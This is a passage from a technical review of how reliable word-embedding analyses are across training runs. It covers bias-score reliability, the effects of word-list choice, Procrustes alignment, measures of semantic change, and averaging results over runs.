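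They estimated reliability with an intraclass correlation that counts shared shifts as noise. They calculated it for each gender pair across the target words, and for each target word across the 23 gender pairs. A high value for a gender pair means that the differences between target words, such as "nurse" and "carpenter", reappear with another seed. A high value for a target word means that if "nurse", for example, scores lower with "he" and "she" than with "uncle" and "aunt", it will probably do so again with another seed.

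Most words and most gender pairs had a reliability above 0.6, whichever bias score the researchers used. Rare words were less reliable. For skip-gram on WikiText-103, about one in 10,000 common words had a reliability below 0.5, compared with about one in 1,000 words in the full vocabulary. Repeating part of the experiment with 100 dimensions, or with fewer passes through the data, changed the values but not the overall pattern.

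These results are encouraging, but a word's bias score can be reliable and still change sign if its average is close to zero, as the score for "journalist" did in the earlier example.

Du and colleagues also used a regression to find out which words have reliable scores. It explained 52% of the variance in reliability. The best predictor was how little a word's vector moved between runs after the researchers rotated the spaces into alignment. Frequent words and words with short vectors also had more reliable scores. The choice between skip-gram and GloVe accounted for 18% of the variance, the corpus for 1%, and the scoring formula for 0.4%. The researchers used default settings for both algorithms, so they do not conclude that either is better. Among the gender pairs, singular ones such as "boy" and "girl" were more reliable than plurals.

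### Three formulas that agree poorly

Agreement between the three formulas was much worse than agreement between seeds. Random seeds cannot explain this, since Du and colleagues averaged each score over the 32 runs before comparing the formulas. They conclude that the formulas may measure quite different aspects of gender bias.

The three scores may disagree less than the intraclass correlation suggests. Across target words, the difference of cosines had a correlation of 0.92 with RIPA and 0.90 with the neighbour-based score, and RIPA had a correlation of 0.84 with the neighbour-based score. Unlike these correlations, the intraclass correlation is lower when scores have different scales, and these scales differ greatly. In the downloaded word2vec vectors that Zhang and colleagues studied, the standard deviation across common words was 0.053 for the difference of cosines, 0.239 for RIPA and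 0.431 for the neighbour-based score. Even two perfectly correlated scores with standard deviations of 0.053 and 0.239 have an intraclass correlation of only 0.42 unless they are rescaled first. The choice of formula may therefore matter less to a researcher who wants to rank words than to one who wants to know how biased a word is.

### Retraining and scores for groups of words

WEAT effect sizes also vary between runs. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how much each document in a corpus contributes to bias. Removing one document and retraining did not work because the variation between runs hid the effect. They therefore trained GloVe several times on each corpus with different seeds to establish a baseline.

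| Corpus | Target lists | Attribute lists | Mean effect size | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple English Wikipedia | science, arts | male, female | 0.957 | 0.150 |
| Simple English Wikipedia | instruments, weapons | pleasant, unpleasant | 0.108 | 0.213 |
| *New York Times*, 1987–2007 | science, arts | male, female | 1.14 | 0.124 |
| *New York Times*, 1987–2007 | instruments, weapons | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.32 | 0.056 |

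Three of the four means lie more than six standard deviations from zero, so retraining with a new seed would almost never change the sign of the score. The fourth is the instruments test on Wikipedia. If its effect sizes follow a normal distribution, about 31% of runs would associate weapons, rather than instruments, with pleasant words.

The *New York Times* result for science and the arts was far more sensitive to the choice of documents. Brunet and colleagues predicted which articles raised the effect size most, and when they removed 1,000 of them, or 0.07% of the collection, and retrained, the effect size changed sign. This is a worst case, because the articles were selected for their predicted effect. When the researchers instead removed 36 random sets of documents across the two corpora, only two sets produced a significant change, about what chance would give at the 5% level.

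Many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers". "Astronomy" and "hers" are among the rarest words in the test's lists, and a few documents can change a rare word's vector a lot. WEAT gives every word in a list equal weight, so one rare word's unstable vector affects the whole score.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, also found that results varied more on some tests than on others. They trained 20 word2vec models with 500 dimensions on a large collection of news and Wikipedia text, changing only the random seed. All the models scored between 76.2% and 76.7% on word analogies, and all showed strong gender associations in WEAT. But results on three tests of associations with race varied substantially, and in many cases the seed determined whether the association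 was statistically significant.

Rare words may explain this too. Tests of racial bias typically represent each group by a list of first names, most of which are much rarer than "he" or "she". D'Amour and colleagues did not test this explanation. They expect that other training texts could make other associations unstable.

Comparing runs by significance also exaggerates their disagreement, since p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 can come from nearly equal effect sizes. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that WEAT can confirm a stereotype in a model but cannot prove that the model has none. A researcher with several runs learns more from the spread of effect sizes than from the number of significant results.

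### Why bias scores can be steadier than neighbour lists

Suppose each cosine varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, as Rettenmeier found for "momentum" and its neighbours. This is enough to reorder near-ties in a neighbour list, but words differ much more in their bias scores than successive neighbours do in their cosines. If a bias score is the difference of two cosines that vary independently, its standard deviation between runs would be about 0.014. Zhang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.053 between words, so noise would make up only about 7% of that variance, and the reliability would be about 0.93.

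This calculation is rough because the two figures come from different corpora. Scores near zero remain fragile. If the scores follow a normal distribution centred on zero, about a fifth of words score within 0.014 of zero, and many of those scores could change sign in another training run.

Averaging reduces the noise further. A WEAT with eight words in each of its four lists uses 256 cosines. If all of them varied independently, the noise in the difference between the two target lists would be only 0.0025. The real reduction is smaller because all the cosines that involve "physics" change together when its vector moves. The neighbour-based score also averages out some changes. If retraining replaces 20 of a word's 100 neighbours with words that lean male and female in the same proportions as the old ones, the score stays the same.

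The published figures don't measure this advantage fairly, because the studies of bias scores mostly used more text. Antoniak and Mimno's earlier study of neighbour lists used the same two Reddit forums as Du and colleagues, but with only about 15 million words from AskScience and 4 million from AskHistorians. Du and colleagues had roughly 11 and 33 times as much, by their own count. They may have overcounted, since they reported 527 million tokens for WikiText-103, and Antoniak and Mimno later counted 99 million words in it. Even if they overcounted the Reddit text by the same factor, their corpora would still be about two and six times as large.

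Du and colleagues also kept the documents fixed, whereas the most worrying neighbour lists, such as those for "pregnancy", came from bootstrap samples. A fair comparison would require computing neighbour lists and bias scores from the same set of runs.

### Changing the word lists instead of the run

The researcher also chooses the gender words, and this choice can change a score even when the vectors stay the same. Zhang and colleagues showed this with one downloaded set of word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They scored 320 professions with ten pairs of gender words and recorded which gender each pair assigned to each profession. They measured agreement between the pairs with kappa, which is 0 when the pairs agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

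| Score | Agreement on direction (kappa) | Changes of pair that moved the score by at least one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of cosines | 0.45 | 69% |
| RIPA | 0.42 | 66% |
| Neighbour-based | 0.29 | 71% |

If the word pairs assign each gender equally often, a kappa of 0.45 means that two pairs agree on about 73% of professions. All ten pairs gave the same direction for only about a quarter of the professions with the difference of cosines or RIPA, and for fewer than 15% with the neighbour-based score. RIPA scored "surgeon" as male with "he" and "she" but as female with "man" and "woman". Small changes to the target word could also reverse the direction. With "he" and "she", the difference of cosines scored "surgeon" as male and "surgeons" as female.

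Du and colleagues report that scores are generally consistent across gender pairs, which seems to contradict this. They measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which was mostly above the common threshold of 0.7. But alpha describes the reliability of all the pairs together and rises with the number of pairs. With 23 pairs of equal variance, an average correlation of just 0.09 between pairs is enough for an alpha of 0.7. Alpha also ignores a shift that affects all professions equally, although such a shift can change the scores of many professions from male to female. So an average over 23 pairs may rank words consistently even though the individual pairs often disagree.

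The experiment by Du and colleagues also shows how changing the gender pair compares with retraining. They calculate a target word's reliability by counting differences between gender pairs as signal and differences between seeds as noise. A value of 0.6 means that the gender pairs contribute 1.5 times as much variance as retraining, and a value of 0.9 means nine times as much. Most words were above 0.6, so for most words, swapping one gender pair for another usually changes the bias score more than retraining with a new seed.

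*Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) extended the question to whole word lists, or "seeds". Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 lists from 18 influential papers and trained skip-gram on 20 bootstrap samples of each of four corpora: *New York Times* articles, WikiText-103, Goodreads reviews of romance books, and Goodreads reviews of history and biography books. In one example, a scholar wants to know whether reviewers portray women more negatively in romance or in history and biography. They measured how close different published lists of female words lay to the average of a list of unpleasant words. With some lists the two genres showed no significant difference, and with others the difference was much larger. The results for history and biography varied widely from list to list, but those for romance were consistent.

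They point out that a permutation test doesn't cover this uncertainty either, because it only rearranges the words that the researcher has already chosen.

Some lists contain errors that would affect every run. One published list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so a study that used it would find an association between women and domestic work partly because the list contains words for women. A list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled". Two lists of surnames meant to represent Black and white Americans shared "harris" and "robinson", and the resulting direction hardly separated the groups.

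How researchers pair the words can also matter. One method finds a gender direction by subtracting the word vectors within each of many pairs and extracting the main direction the differences share. With natural pairs such as "man" and "woman", one direction accounts for much of the variation in these differences. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairing, no single direction dominated. But for words about social class, the main direction explained more variation with shuffled pairs than with the original pairs, such as "richest" and "poorest".

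Antoniak and Mimno had not released their code, so van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt the experiments from the paper's description and correspondence with Antoniak. They reproduced most of the results, again with 20 bootstrap samples per corpus. Even after they averaged over the samples, the similarity between female words and unpleasantness varied greatly depending on which list of female words they used. They only partly reproduced the finding that a direction explains less variation when the two lists that define it are more alike. This held for WikiText-103 and the *New York Times*, but the relationship was almost absent or slightly reversed in the book reviews.

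A difference in bias scores between word lists may be real rather than noise, because the lists can measure different kinds of association. For example, "mother" and "father" carry associations with family that "she" and "he" do not. Li and Ni's rule for settings can also apply to word lists, so a study would report each list separately if its claim names the gender words and average over reasonable lists if it does not.

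### Bias scores in language models

Measuring bias in contextual embeddings requires more choices, because a word has no single vector. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) applies WEAT to BERT by giving the model each word on its own, computing an effect size at every layer and averaging over the layers. Other studies of language models measure predictions instead of distances, so they do not show whether retraining changes the geometry of the embedding space.

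Tang and Jiang computed their ratios of "he" to "she" for 923 professions in five BERT runs with different random seeds. The scores from two runs correlated at about 0.60, and every pair correlated above 0.40. If the runs are equally noisy, this correlation estimates the reliability of a single run, so only about 60% of the variance between professions would be consistent across runs. Tang and Jiang averaged each run's scores over many late stages of training, and scores from a single stage would probably agree less.

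They had only one run of RoBERTa, a related model, and used it to study changes during training. In the second half of training, long after the model's loss had levelled off, the standard deviation of a profession's bias score was between 21% and 95% of the score's mean. Scores for professions estimated to be common in the training text fluctuated about as much as scores for rare ones.

D'Amour and colleagues tested five larger BERT models, again identical except for the seed, on StereoSet. In this test, a model chooses between stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and nonsensical ways to complete a text. The models' overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard at the time, which differed in size, design and training data. The part of the score that measures stereotyping varied more than the part that measures whether a model avoids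 nonsense. Scores for separate categories, such as gender or race, varied more than the totals, perhaps because averaging hides some of the differences between runs.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) repeated only the last stage of training, because repeating all of it for a much larger model takes a lot of compute. They trained two existing models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, further to follow instructions, using three random seeds for each. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring. In an anchoring test, the model chooses how much of a budget to allocate, with or without first reading a question that mentions 74%, and the score reflects how far the number shifts its answer. The bias scores varied somewhat between seeds, slightly more than scores for abilities such as factual knowledge.

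Itzhak and colleagues also swapped the two models' instruction data. The resulting bias patterns grouped more clearly by original model than by instruction data, so they concluded that pretraining, the long first stage on general text, is the main source of these biases. But each original model came from a single pretraining run, so the differences they attribute to pretraining could include the effect of its random seed, which was clear in the BERT experiments.

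## What aligning two spaces can and cannot repair

The orientation of a trained embedding space is random, so the same word usually gets very different coordinates in two runs. Researchers often rotate one space to match the other as closely as possible. This makes vectors from different runs comparable, but it leaves neighbour lists and bias scores unchanged because they depend on angles within one space.

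### Finding the best rotation

Take N words that occur in both runs. Put their vectors from run 1 in a table X, with one column per word and one row for each of the D dimensions, and their vectors from run 2 in a table Y with the columns in the same order. The orthogonal Procrustes problem asks for the orthogonal matrix Q, a rotation or reflection, that minimises

‖QX − Y‖²

This is the sum of the squared distances between the rotated vectors from run 1 and their counterparts in run 2. Schönemann published a solution in 1966. It takes four steps:

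1. Expand the square. Rotating X doesn't change its lengths, so the total is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice the sum of the dot products Qxᵢ · yᵢ. Only that sum depends on Q, and the best Q makes it as large as possible.
2. Write the sum as tr(QᵀM), where M = YXᵀ is a D × D table and tr adds up the entries on the diagonal.
3. Apply singular value decomposition, M = UΣVᵀ. The sum becomes tr(ZΣ), where Z = VᵀQᵀU. This equals z₁₁σ₁ + z₂₂σ₂ + …, where the σ's are the singular values, none of which is negative.
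4. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices and therefore orthogonal itself, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry equals 1, which makes Z the identity matrix. Solving VᵀQᵀU = I gives Q = UVᵀ.

Here is an invented case with two dimensions and three words:

| Word | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 1 after rotation | Cosine between runs, before | Cosine between runs, after |
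|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | (4, 3) | (−4, 3) | (−3, 4) | −0.28 | 0.96 |
| tea | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| milk | (4, −3) | (4, 3) | (3, 4) | 0.28 | 0.96 |

The rows of M are (0, −24) and (49, 0), and its singular values are 49 and 24. V is the identity matrix and U has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), so Q is a quarter turn that sends (a, b) to (−b, a). The remaining squared distance is 75 + 75 − 2 × (49 + 24) = 4, and "coffee" and "milk" contribute 2 each.

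### A rotation leaves every cosine as it was

In run 1 the cosine between "coffee" and "tea" is 0.80, and in run 2 it is 0.60. After the rotation, the cosine in run 1 is still 0.80. No rotation can remove this difference in how similar the two words are.

In the first three of Rettenmeier's 128 word2vec runs on the English Wikipedia, the cosine between "cat" and "dog" was 0.6805, 0.6840 and 0.6782. The neighbour lists for "momentum" also differed between runs. Rotating the spaces to align them removes none of these differences, and it does not change a bias score that takes all its vectors from one run. Aligning the runs before comparing neighbour lists therefore does not make the lists any more reliable.

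Alignment is necessary when an analysis combines coordinates, directions or whole vectors from different runs. For instance, a researcher might compute a gender direction in one run and project words from another run onto it, or a company might feed new vectors to a classifier trained on old ones. Without alignment, both would get meaningless results.

### An image classifier trained three times

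Li and Ni measured how much alignment affects coordinates. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, three times on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and recorded the 512 numbers that each network computed for every test image just before its output layer. For each dimension, they correlated the images' values in one run with their values in another. The average correlation, which estimates the reliability of a single dimension, was 0.003.

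Dimension 17 in one run has no particular connection to dimension 17 in another, so the low average before alignment does not mean that retraining reproduces almost nothing. Li and Ni fitted a Procrustes rotation on a random half of the test images and repeated the measurement on the other half, where the average rose to 0.813. The result hardly depended on which run served as the reference (0.812 to 0.814) or on whether they fitted the rotation on 25% or 75% of the images (0.807 to 0.817). On CIFAR-10, the average rose from 0.005 to 0.902.

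They also correlated the distances between random pairs of images across runs, which requires no alignment, and got 0.823. Images that were close together in one run therefore tended to be close together in the others even before the rotation, which made this similarity visible in the coordinates.

The experiment doesn't show whether the networks learned the same 512 features in a different order or mixed them together differently, since reordering the dimensions is itself an orthogonal transformation. There is some reason to expect the networks to favor particular coordinates, because the last step before averaging replaces negative values with zero. The 512 numbers are therefore never negative, whereas a rotated copy would usually contain negative numbers. For this reason, Li and Ni describe the freedom to rotate as only approximate.

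### When a close alignment exists

Two spaces with identical dot products always match exactly after some rotation. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, worked out what happens when the dot products agree only approximately. They proved that if

‖XᵀX − YᵀY‖ ≤ ε

then the best rotation achieves

‖QX − Y‖ ≤ (2D)^¼ √ε

XᵀX contains the dot products of all pairs of words in run 1, and YᵀY contains those in run 2. If the dot products differ by δ (root-mean-square, over all pairs), the mean squared distance between a word's two aligned vectors is at most √(2D) δ. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so the average cosine between them is at least 1 − √(2D) δ/2.

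The next table applies this formula to the typical changes in cosine that Rettenmeier found for 300-dimensional word2vec vectors on the Polish Wikipedia.

| What differed between runs | Typical change in a cosine (δ) | Guaranteed average cosine after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 0.013 | 0.84 |
| Seed and document order | 0.030 | 0.63 |
| Documents included | 0.057 | 0.30 |

With 300 dimensions, the guarantee becomes uninformative once δ reaches about 0.08. It describes the worst case, and real runs may align much better. The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because Maystre and colleagues constructed an example that reaches it exactly. Unlike earlier bounds, it doesn't depend on the smallest singular value of X or, for a fixed δ, grow with the number of words, which matters for vocabularies of hundreds of thousands of words.

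The theorem guarantees a close alignment when the two runs already produce similar dot products. Good alignment is therefore a result of stable geometry, and aligning the spaces cannot make unstable geometry stable.

### Rotations or general linear maps

A general linear map can stretch and shear as well as rotate, so it always fits the words used to estimate it at least as well as a rotation does. In 300 dimensions, it has 90,000 adjustable parameters, about twice as many as a rotation, which has 44,850.

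This flexibility makes overfitting easy. A general linear map can send any 300 linearly independent vectors exactly onto any other 300 vectors, even if the two spaces have nothing in common. A rotation can do this only in special cases, such as when the vectors in each set are at right angles to each other and all the vectors in both sets have the same length. With either kind of map, a good fit on a few hundred words in 300 dimensions is weak evidence that two runs agree. A better test is to fit the map on some words and measure agreement on others, as Li and Ni did with images.

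Maystre and colleagues compared the two kinds of map on film recommendations, using the MovieLens dataset of 25 million ratings. They retrained a recommender in four consecutive months, each time on the previous six months of data. They then searched for each film's 100 most similar films by comparing its vector from a later month with the other films' vectors from the first month. Without alignment, the search failed. The orthogonal map recovered more of the correct films than the general linear map or any other method they tried.

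They also trained classifiers to predict a film's genres from the first month's vectors and applied them to later vectors. The orthogonal map again beat the general one. Three methods that changed the training itself, including one that started each new run from the old vectors, did better than both maps. But these methods also beat classifiers that the researchers had retrained on the new vectors, so part of their advantage came from better vectors rather than better alignment.

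Results like these favour rotations, but they don't show which map suits a given claim. If two models make identical predictions but their embeddings differ by a stretch, a rotation leaves a large error. Researchers could check for this by fitting both a rotation and a more general map, which allows stretching, and comparing their errors on held-out words. If the general map does much better, the runs probably contain similar information but give different cosines, and the researcher should not trust the neighbour lists.

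A general linear map can also bring neighbour lists closer together, but that agreement is hard to interpret because the map was chosen to make one run match the other. Some methods change both spaces. Şahin, Caceres and colleagues (2017), in *Consistent Alignment of Word Embedding Models*, retrained a 200-dimensional model on the same Wikipedia text and found low neighbour overlap, only slightly higher for the most frequent words. They then mapped local neighbourhoods from two runs into a joint 50-dimensional space, adding artificial "latent words" between the real ones to guide the mapping. The latent words helped the joint space preserve the neighbours that the two runs shared, especially in lists of more than 12. However, this preliminary test covered only selected neighbourhoods and did not check whether a third run would give the same neighbours.

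### Which words should fix the rotation

The choice of anchor words, the words used to fit the map, matters most when the two spaces come from different texts. Procrustes alignment fits the map by bringing the anchors as close as possible to their counterparts, including any whose meaning has changed. Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues (2021), in *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change*, call this a self-contradicting objective when a study uses the whole vocabulary as anchors to find the words that changed.

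Suppose three words have two-dimensional vectors of equal length. Two of them, at right angles to each other, are identical in both spaces, and the third has turned by 90°. The best-fitting rotation turns the first space by 26.6°, so the stable words appear to have moved by 26.6° and the changed word by only 63.4°. With a hundred stable words, the error would shrink to about half a degree, so a few changed words have little effect on the alignment in a large vocabulary. A large group of words that move together can still distort the result.

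Personal names seem to be such a group. Gonen and colleagues found that names often rank among the most changed words after alignment, although their use has not really changed. Removing all names beforehand would avoid this but also hide real differences. For example, performers who tweet about "Harlem" mostly mean the neighbourhood, while athletes mostly mean a basketball team. Fitting the rotation only on words that seem stable has a similar drawback, because the researcher must decide in advance which words haven't changed.

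### Measuring changes in word meaning

Research on how word meanings change depends heavily on alignment. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) used PPMI, PPMI with SVD, and skip-gram to train separate embeddings for each decade in six collections of English, French, German and Chinese texts, covering up to 200 years. They measured change in two ways.

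The first way follows the cosine between two words from decade to decade, which needs no alignment. For example, the cosine of "gay" with "happy" should fall during the 20th century, and its cosine with "homosexual" should rise. On 28 shifts that linguists had documented, all three methods usually found the right direction. Skip-gram got all of them right on the largest English collection, and 89% of its results were statistically significant.

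The second way measures how far a word's own vector has moved, which requires a common coordinate system. PPMI vectors already have one, since each coordinate corresponds to a particular context word. For SVD and skip-gram, Hamilton and colleagues aligned each decade to the next with Procrustes. They computed the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between a word's two vectors and, for each method, examined the ten English words that had moved furthest between the 1900s and the 1990s. Seven of skip-gram's ten words had really changed in meaning, compared with four for SVD and one for PPMI. "Headed", for instance, once referred mainly to the top of a body or object and later to a direction of travel. But "romance" was on skip-gram's list because some scanned novels included advertisements.

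They derived two proposed laws from such distances. Under the law of conformity, frequent words change more slowly than rare ones. Under the law of innovation, words with many senses change faster than words with few, after controlling for frequency.

### The distance to expect when nothing has changed

A word's vector moves even when its meaning doesn't, and Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, proved how far it should move on average. Let x and y be two vectors for the same word, scaled to length 1 and drawn independently from the same distribution. Their squared distance is

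|x − y|² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y)

The squared distance between two unit vectors is twice their cosine distance. Averaged over pairs of independent runs, the squared distance is also twice the sum of the variances of the coordinates, so the average cosine distance equals that sum. If each of 300 coordinates has a variance of 0.0005 between runs, the expected cosine distance is 300 × 0.0005 = 0.15. It is zero only if the vector never varies between runs. This proof assumes that both vectors use the same coordinates. When the spaces are trained separately, any error in aligning them adds to the distance.

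To be evidence of a change in meaning, the distance a word moves between two corpora must at least exceed the distance it moves between two aligned runs on the same corpus. If "journalist" moves by 0.20 between two decades and by 0.18 between two runs on one of those decades, the 0.20 is almost no evidence that its meaning changed. Some words vary more between runs than others, so each word needs its own comparison.

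Even this baseline is too low for claims about a language rather than particular texts, because a different selection of books would also move the vectors. Dubossarsky and colleagues built two controls that include this variation. Their real data were five-word sequences from English fiction between 1900 and 1999, 10 million for each year, grouped by decade. In the first control, they shuffled the sequences between decades, so that each group contained text from the whole century. In the second, they drew 30 samples of 10 million sequences from the single year 1999. Words could not have changed meaning between the groups in the first control or between the samples in the second.

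With vectors from PPMI and SVD, the average word moved less in the shuffled decades than in the real ones, but it still clearly moved. The correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change was −0.748 in the real decades and −0.747 in the shuffled ones. Most of the evidence for the law of conformity therefore also appeared in data where no meanings had changed. Rare words appear to move further because the model has fewer examples of them and the SVD step distorts their vectors more.

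A regression was slightly more favorable to the law. Frequency explained 67% of the variance in apparent change in the real decades and 56% in the shuffled ones. When the researchers skipped the SVD step, frequency explained 8% and 0%, respectively. They concluded that frequency probably affects the speed of change, but only slightly. They also found that a word's number of senses added almost nothing to what frequency already explained, which undermines the law of innovation. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018), a survey of the field, considered the question of such laws still open.

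Rettenmeier later repeated the test on 20 decades of American English, comparing the real decades with 20 random batches of the same texts. He used both single runs and spaces averaged over 32 aligned runs to reduce training noise. The table gives the share of the variance in apparent change that frequency explains.

| Algorithm | Real decades, one run | Random batches, one run | Real decades, 32 runs | Random batches, 32 runs |
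|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 30% | 7% | 31% | 0% |
| GloVe | 61% | 45% | 62% | 25% |
| fastText | 20% | 11% | 35% | 8% |

Averaging reduced the spurious effect for all three algorithms but not the effect in the real decades. Rettenmeier takes this as support for the law of conformity, at least in American English. The word2vec result is the most convincing because no effect remains in the control, where no meaning has changed. With GloVe, frequency still explains a quarter of the variance in the control. One likely reason is that all 32 runs for a batch used the same documents, so averaging could not remove differences between the documents in different batches.

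The two studies used different texts and methods, and Rettenmeier included only words that occurred at least 500 times in both decades, which removes the noisiest ones. Together they suggest that frequent words do change more slowly than rarer ones, but that Procrustes distances from single runs exaggerate the difference.

### Comparing spaces without aligning them

Gonen and colleagues avoid alignment by listing a word's 1,000 nearest neighbours in each space and counting the words that appear in both lists. They assume that the word's use differs more when the lists share fewer words. In tweets by older celebrities, "dam" had neighbours such as "river" and "reservoir". Younger celebrities used it as a spelling of "damn", and its neighbours in their tweets included words such as "huh".

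They tested the method on English, French and Hebrew tweets, divided by the author's age, gender or occupation, by day of the week, or by year. For each division, they trained word2vec twice and counted how many of the most changed words appeared in both results. Neighbour comparison gave more consistent results than Procrustes alignment for every division and every list length they tried, from 10 to 1,000 words.

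Lists of 1,000 neighbours are more stable than lists of ten because near-ties at the end of the list affect a much smaller share of it. Gonen and colleagues found that comparing neighbours had a substantial advantage over alignment in all divisions once the lists reached about 250 neighbours.

The more consistent method wasn't always more accurate. Two sets of about 20 German words had human ratings of how much each word's meaning had changed. On one set, neighbour comparison had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the ratings, and alignment had 0.80. On the other, neighbour comparison had 0.59 and alignment had 0.81. Sets this small can't show which method is better in general.

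Neighbour comparison also needs a baseline. If two runs on the same tweets share only 800 of a word's 1,000 neighbours, an overlap of 750 between models trained on two groups of authors is weak evidence that the groups use the word differently.

Yin, Sachidananda and Prabhakar (2018), in *The Global Anchor Method for Quantifying Linguistic Shifts and Domain Adaptation*, compare dot products instead of neighbours. A local version of the method takes a word's dot products with a few chosen anchor words in each space and measures how much they differ. The anchors are reference points within each space and are not used to fit a rotation. The global version uses every shared word as an anchor, so the difference between two spaces is ‖XᵀX − YᵀY‖, the same quantity as in the theorem of Maystre and colleagues. Rotating either space does not change this quantity, and the two spaces can have different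 numbers of dimensions, which the usual form of Procrustes alignment does not allow.

Yin and colleagues proved that the global anchor measure is always between 1 and √2 times the distance after Procrustes alignment if the dimensions of each space are uncorrelated and equal in size. Real embeddings meet this condition only approximately. In a test on vectors for every pair of years from 1900 to 2000, the aligned distance was 0.77 to 0.86 times the global anchor measure, within the predicted range of 0.71 to 1. The two methods should therefore give similar conclusions when comparing whole corpora, and using the global anchor measure instead of alignment does not remove the noise in the vectors.

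A third approach is to train a model on the first corpus and use its word and context vectors as the initial values for a model of the second. Words with similar contexts in both corpora should stay near their starting positions, and words with different contexts should move away. *Effects of Pre- and Post-Processing on type-based Embeddings in Lexical Semantic Change* (Kaiser, Kurtyigit and colleagues, 2021) compared this approach with Procrustes alignment and with "word injection", which merges the corpora, tags each occurrence of a target word with its corpus, and trains a single space in which that word has two vectors.

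They scored each method by the rank correlation between its results and human ratings of how much words had changed. The German corpora had about 67 million tokens each, and the English ones about 6.5 million.

| Method | German, best settings | English, best settings | English, average over settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common starting point | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes alignment | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
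| Word injection | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

With the best settings, the common starting point outperformed the other methods, but the researchers chose those settings using the same ratings they used for scoring. The English results hardly differ between methods when averaged over settings. Corpus size seems to matter more than the choice between these methods.

If a second run starts from the first run's vectors, a rare word may stay near its old position whether or not its meaning has changed, because it receives few updates. Starting this way also makes two runs on the same corpus agree more closely, as fixing the seed does. To find out how much an interpretation depends on chance, a researcher has to start the runs independently.

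## Averaging over runs and putting error bars on results

Aligning two runs does not reduce the differences between their cosines. A researcher can get a more dependable cosine by training the model many times and averaging the cosine across the runs. The spread between runs shows how much to trust a single run.

### The procedure

In a talk about their study, Antoniak and Mimno compare the words nearest to "marijuana" in three corpora. In *New York Times* sports articles they include "testing" and "steroid", in AskScience "tobacco" and "caffeine", and in the 4th Circuit's opinions "heroin", "crack" and "kilograms". It is tempting to conclude that the judges associate marijuana with harder drugs than Reddit users do. A researcher could check this as follows:

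1. Choose the quantity in advance, such as the cosine of "marijuana" with "heroin" minus its cosine with "tobacco".
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the documents in each corpus, or keep the documents and change only the random seed.
3. Train a model from new random starting values.
4. Compute the quantity within that run's embedding space.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then report the mean, the spread and the number of runs.

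Antoniak and Mimno found that about 20 bootstrap samples are enough.

For a neighbour list, the researcher averages each candidate word's cosine over the runs and ranks the words by their averages. This list looks as definite as one from a single run, so it needs a standard deviation beside each word, or the share of runs in which that word reached the top ten.

Step 4 uses the final quantity because averaging its components across runs can give a different answer. In the earlier WEAT example, the two runs had effect sizes of 1.53 and 0.51, which average 1.02. Averaging the six words' association scores first gives an effect size of 1.15, partly because the averaging removes noise from the standard deviation in the denominator. It also produces only one effect size, so there is no spread across runs to report.

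### Why cosines can be averaged and raw vectors cannot

Suppose one run gives "coffee" the vector (4, 3) and "tea" the vector (5, 0), and another run gives the mirror image, (4, −3) and (5, 0). The cosine between the two words is 0.80 in both runs, so the average cosine is 0.80. But averaging the vectors first gives (4, 0) and (5, 0), which have a cosine of 1.

Averaging randomly rotated copies of an embedding space does less extreme damage when the space has more dimensions. With two copies of the same 300-dimensional space, averaging typically changes the cosine between unrelated words by about 0.04, four times the between-run standard deviation that Rettenmeier found for "momentum" and its neighbours. Averaging more copies increases the error, up to about 0.06.

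Averaging the vectors makes sense once the runs are aligned, and it is useful when a later step needs one vector per word. The error bars still require the separate runs.

### What the spread includes

| What changes between runs | What the spread includes | Claims it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Starting values and random sampling during training | About the training procedure or the corpus |
| Seed and sample of documents | The above, plus the choice of documents | About the people who wrote the texts |
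| Sample of documents, with scores averaged over several seeds per sample | Mostly the choice of documents | About which source of variation matters more |

Fixing the seed while resampling the documents does not isolate the effect of the documents, because the software would apply the same random numbers to different words and the random choices would still differ.

Subtracting variances separates the two sources of variation with less computation. In Rettenmeier's word2vec runs on the Polish Wikipedia, a cosine typically changed by 0.030 between runs on shuffled documents and by 0.057 between runs on bootstrap samples. If the two sources are independent, their variances add, and the choice of documents accounts for 1 − (0.030/0.057)², or about 72%, of the total variance.

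The two designs also need different error bars. With new seeds only, the standard error of the mean is the standard deviation between runs divided by √K, where K is the number of runs. If ten runs have a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard error is about 0.009. With bootstrap samples, dividing by √K would be a mistake if the claim is about the writers. All the samples come from the same corpus, and drawing more of them doesn't add any documents. The standard deviation across bootstrap runs estimates how much the result might have differed with another collection of texts, and averaging cannot reduce that uncertainty. (It is a slight overestimate, because it also includes the seed noise that averaging does reduce.)

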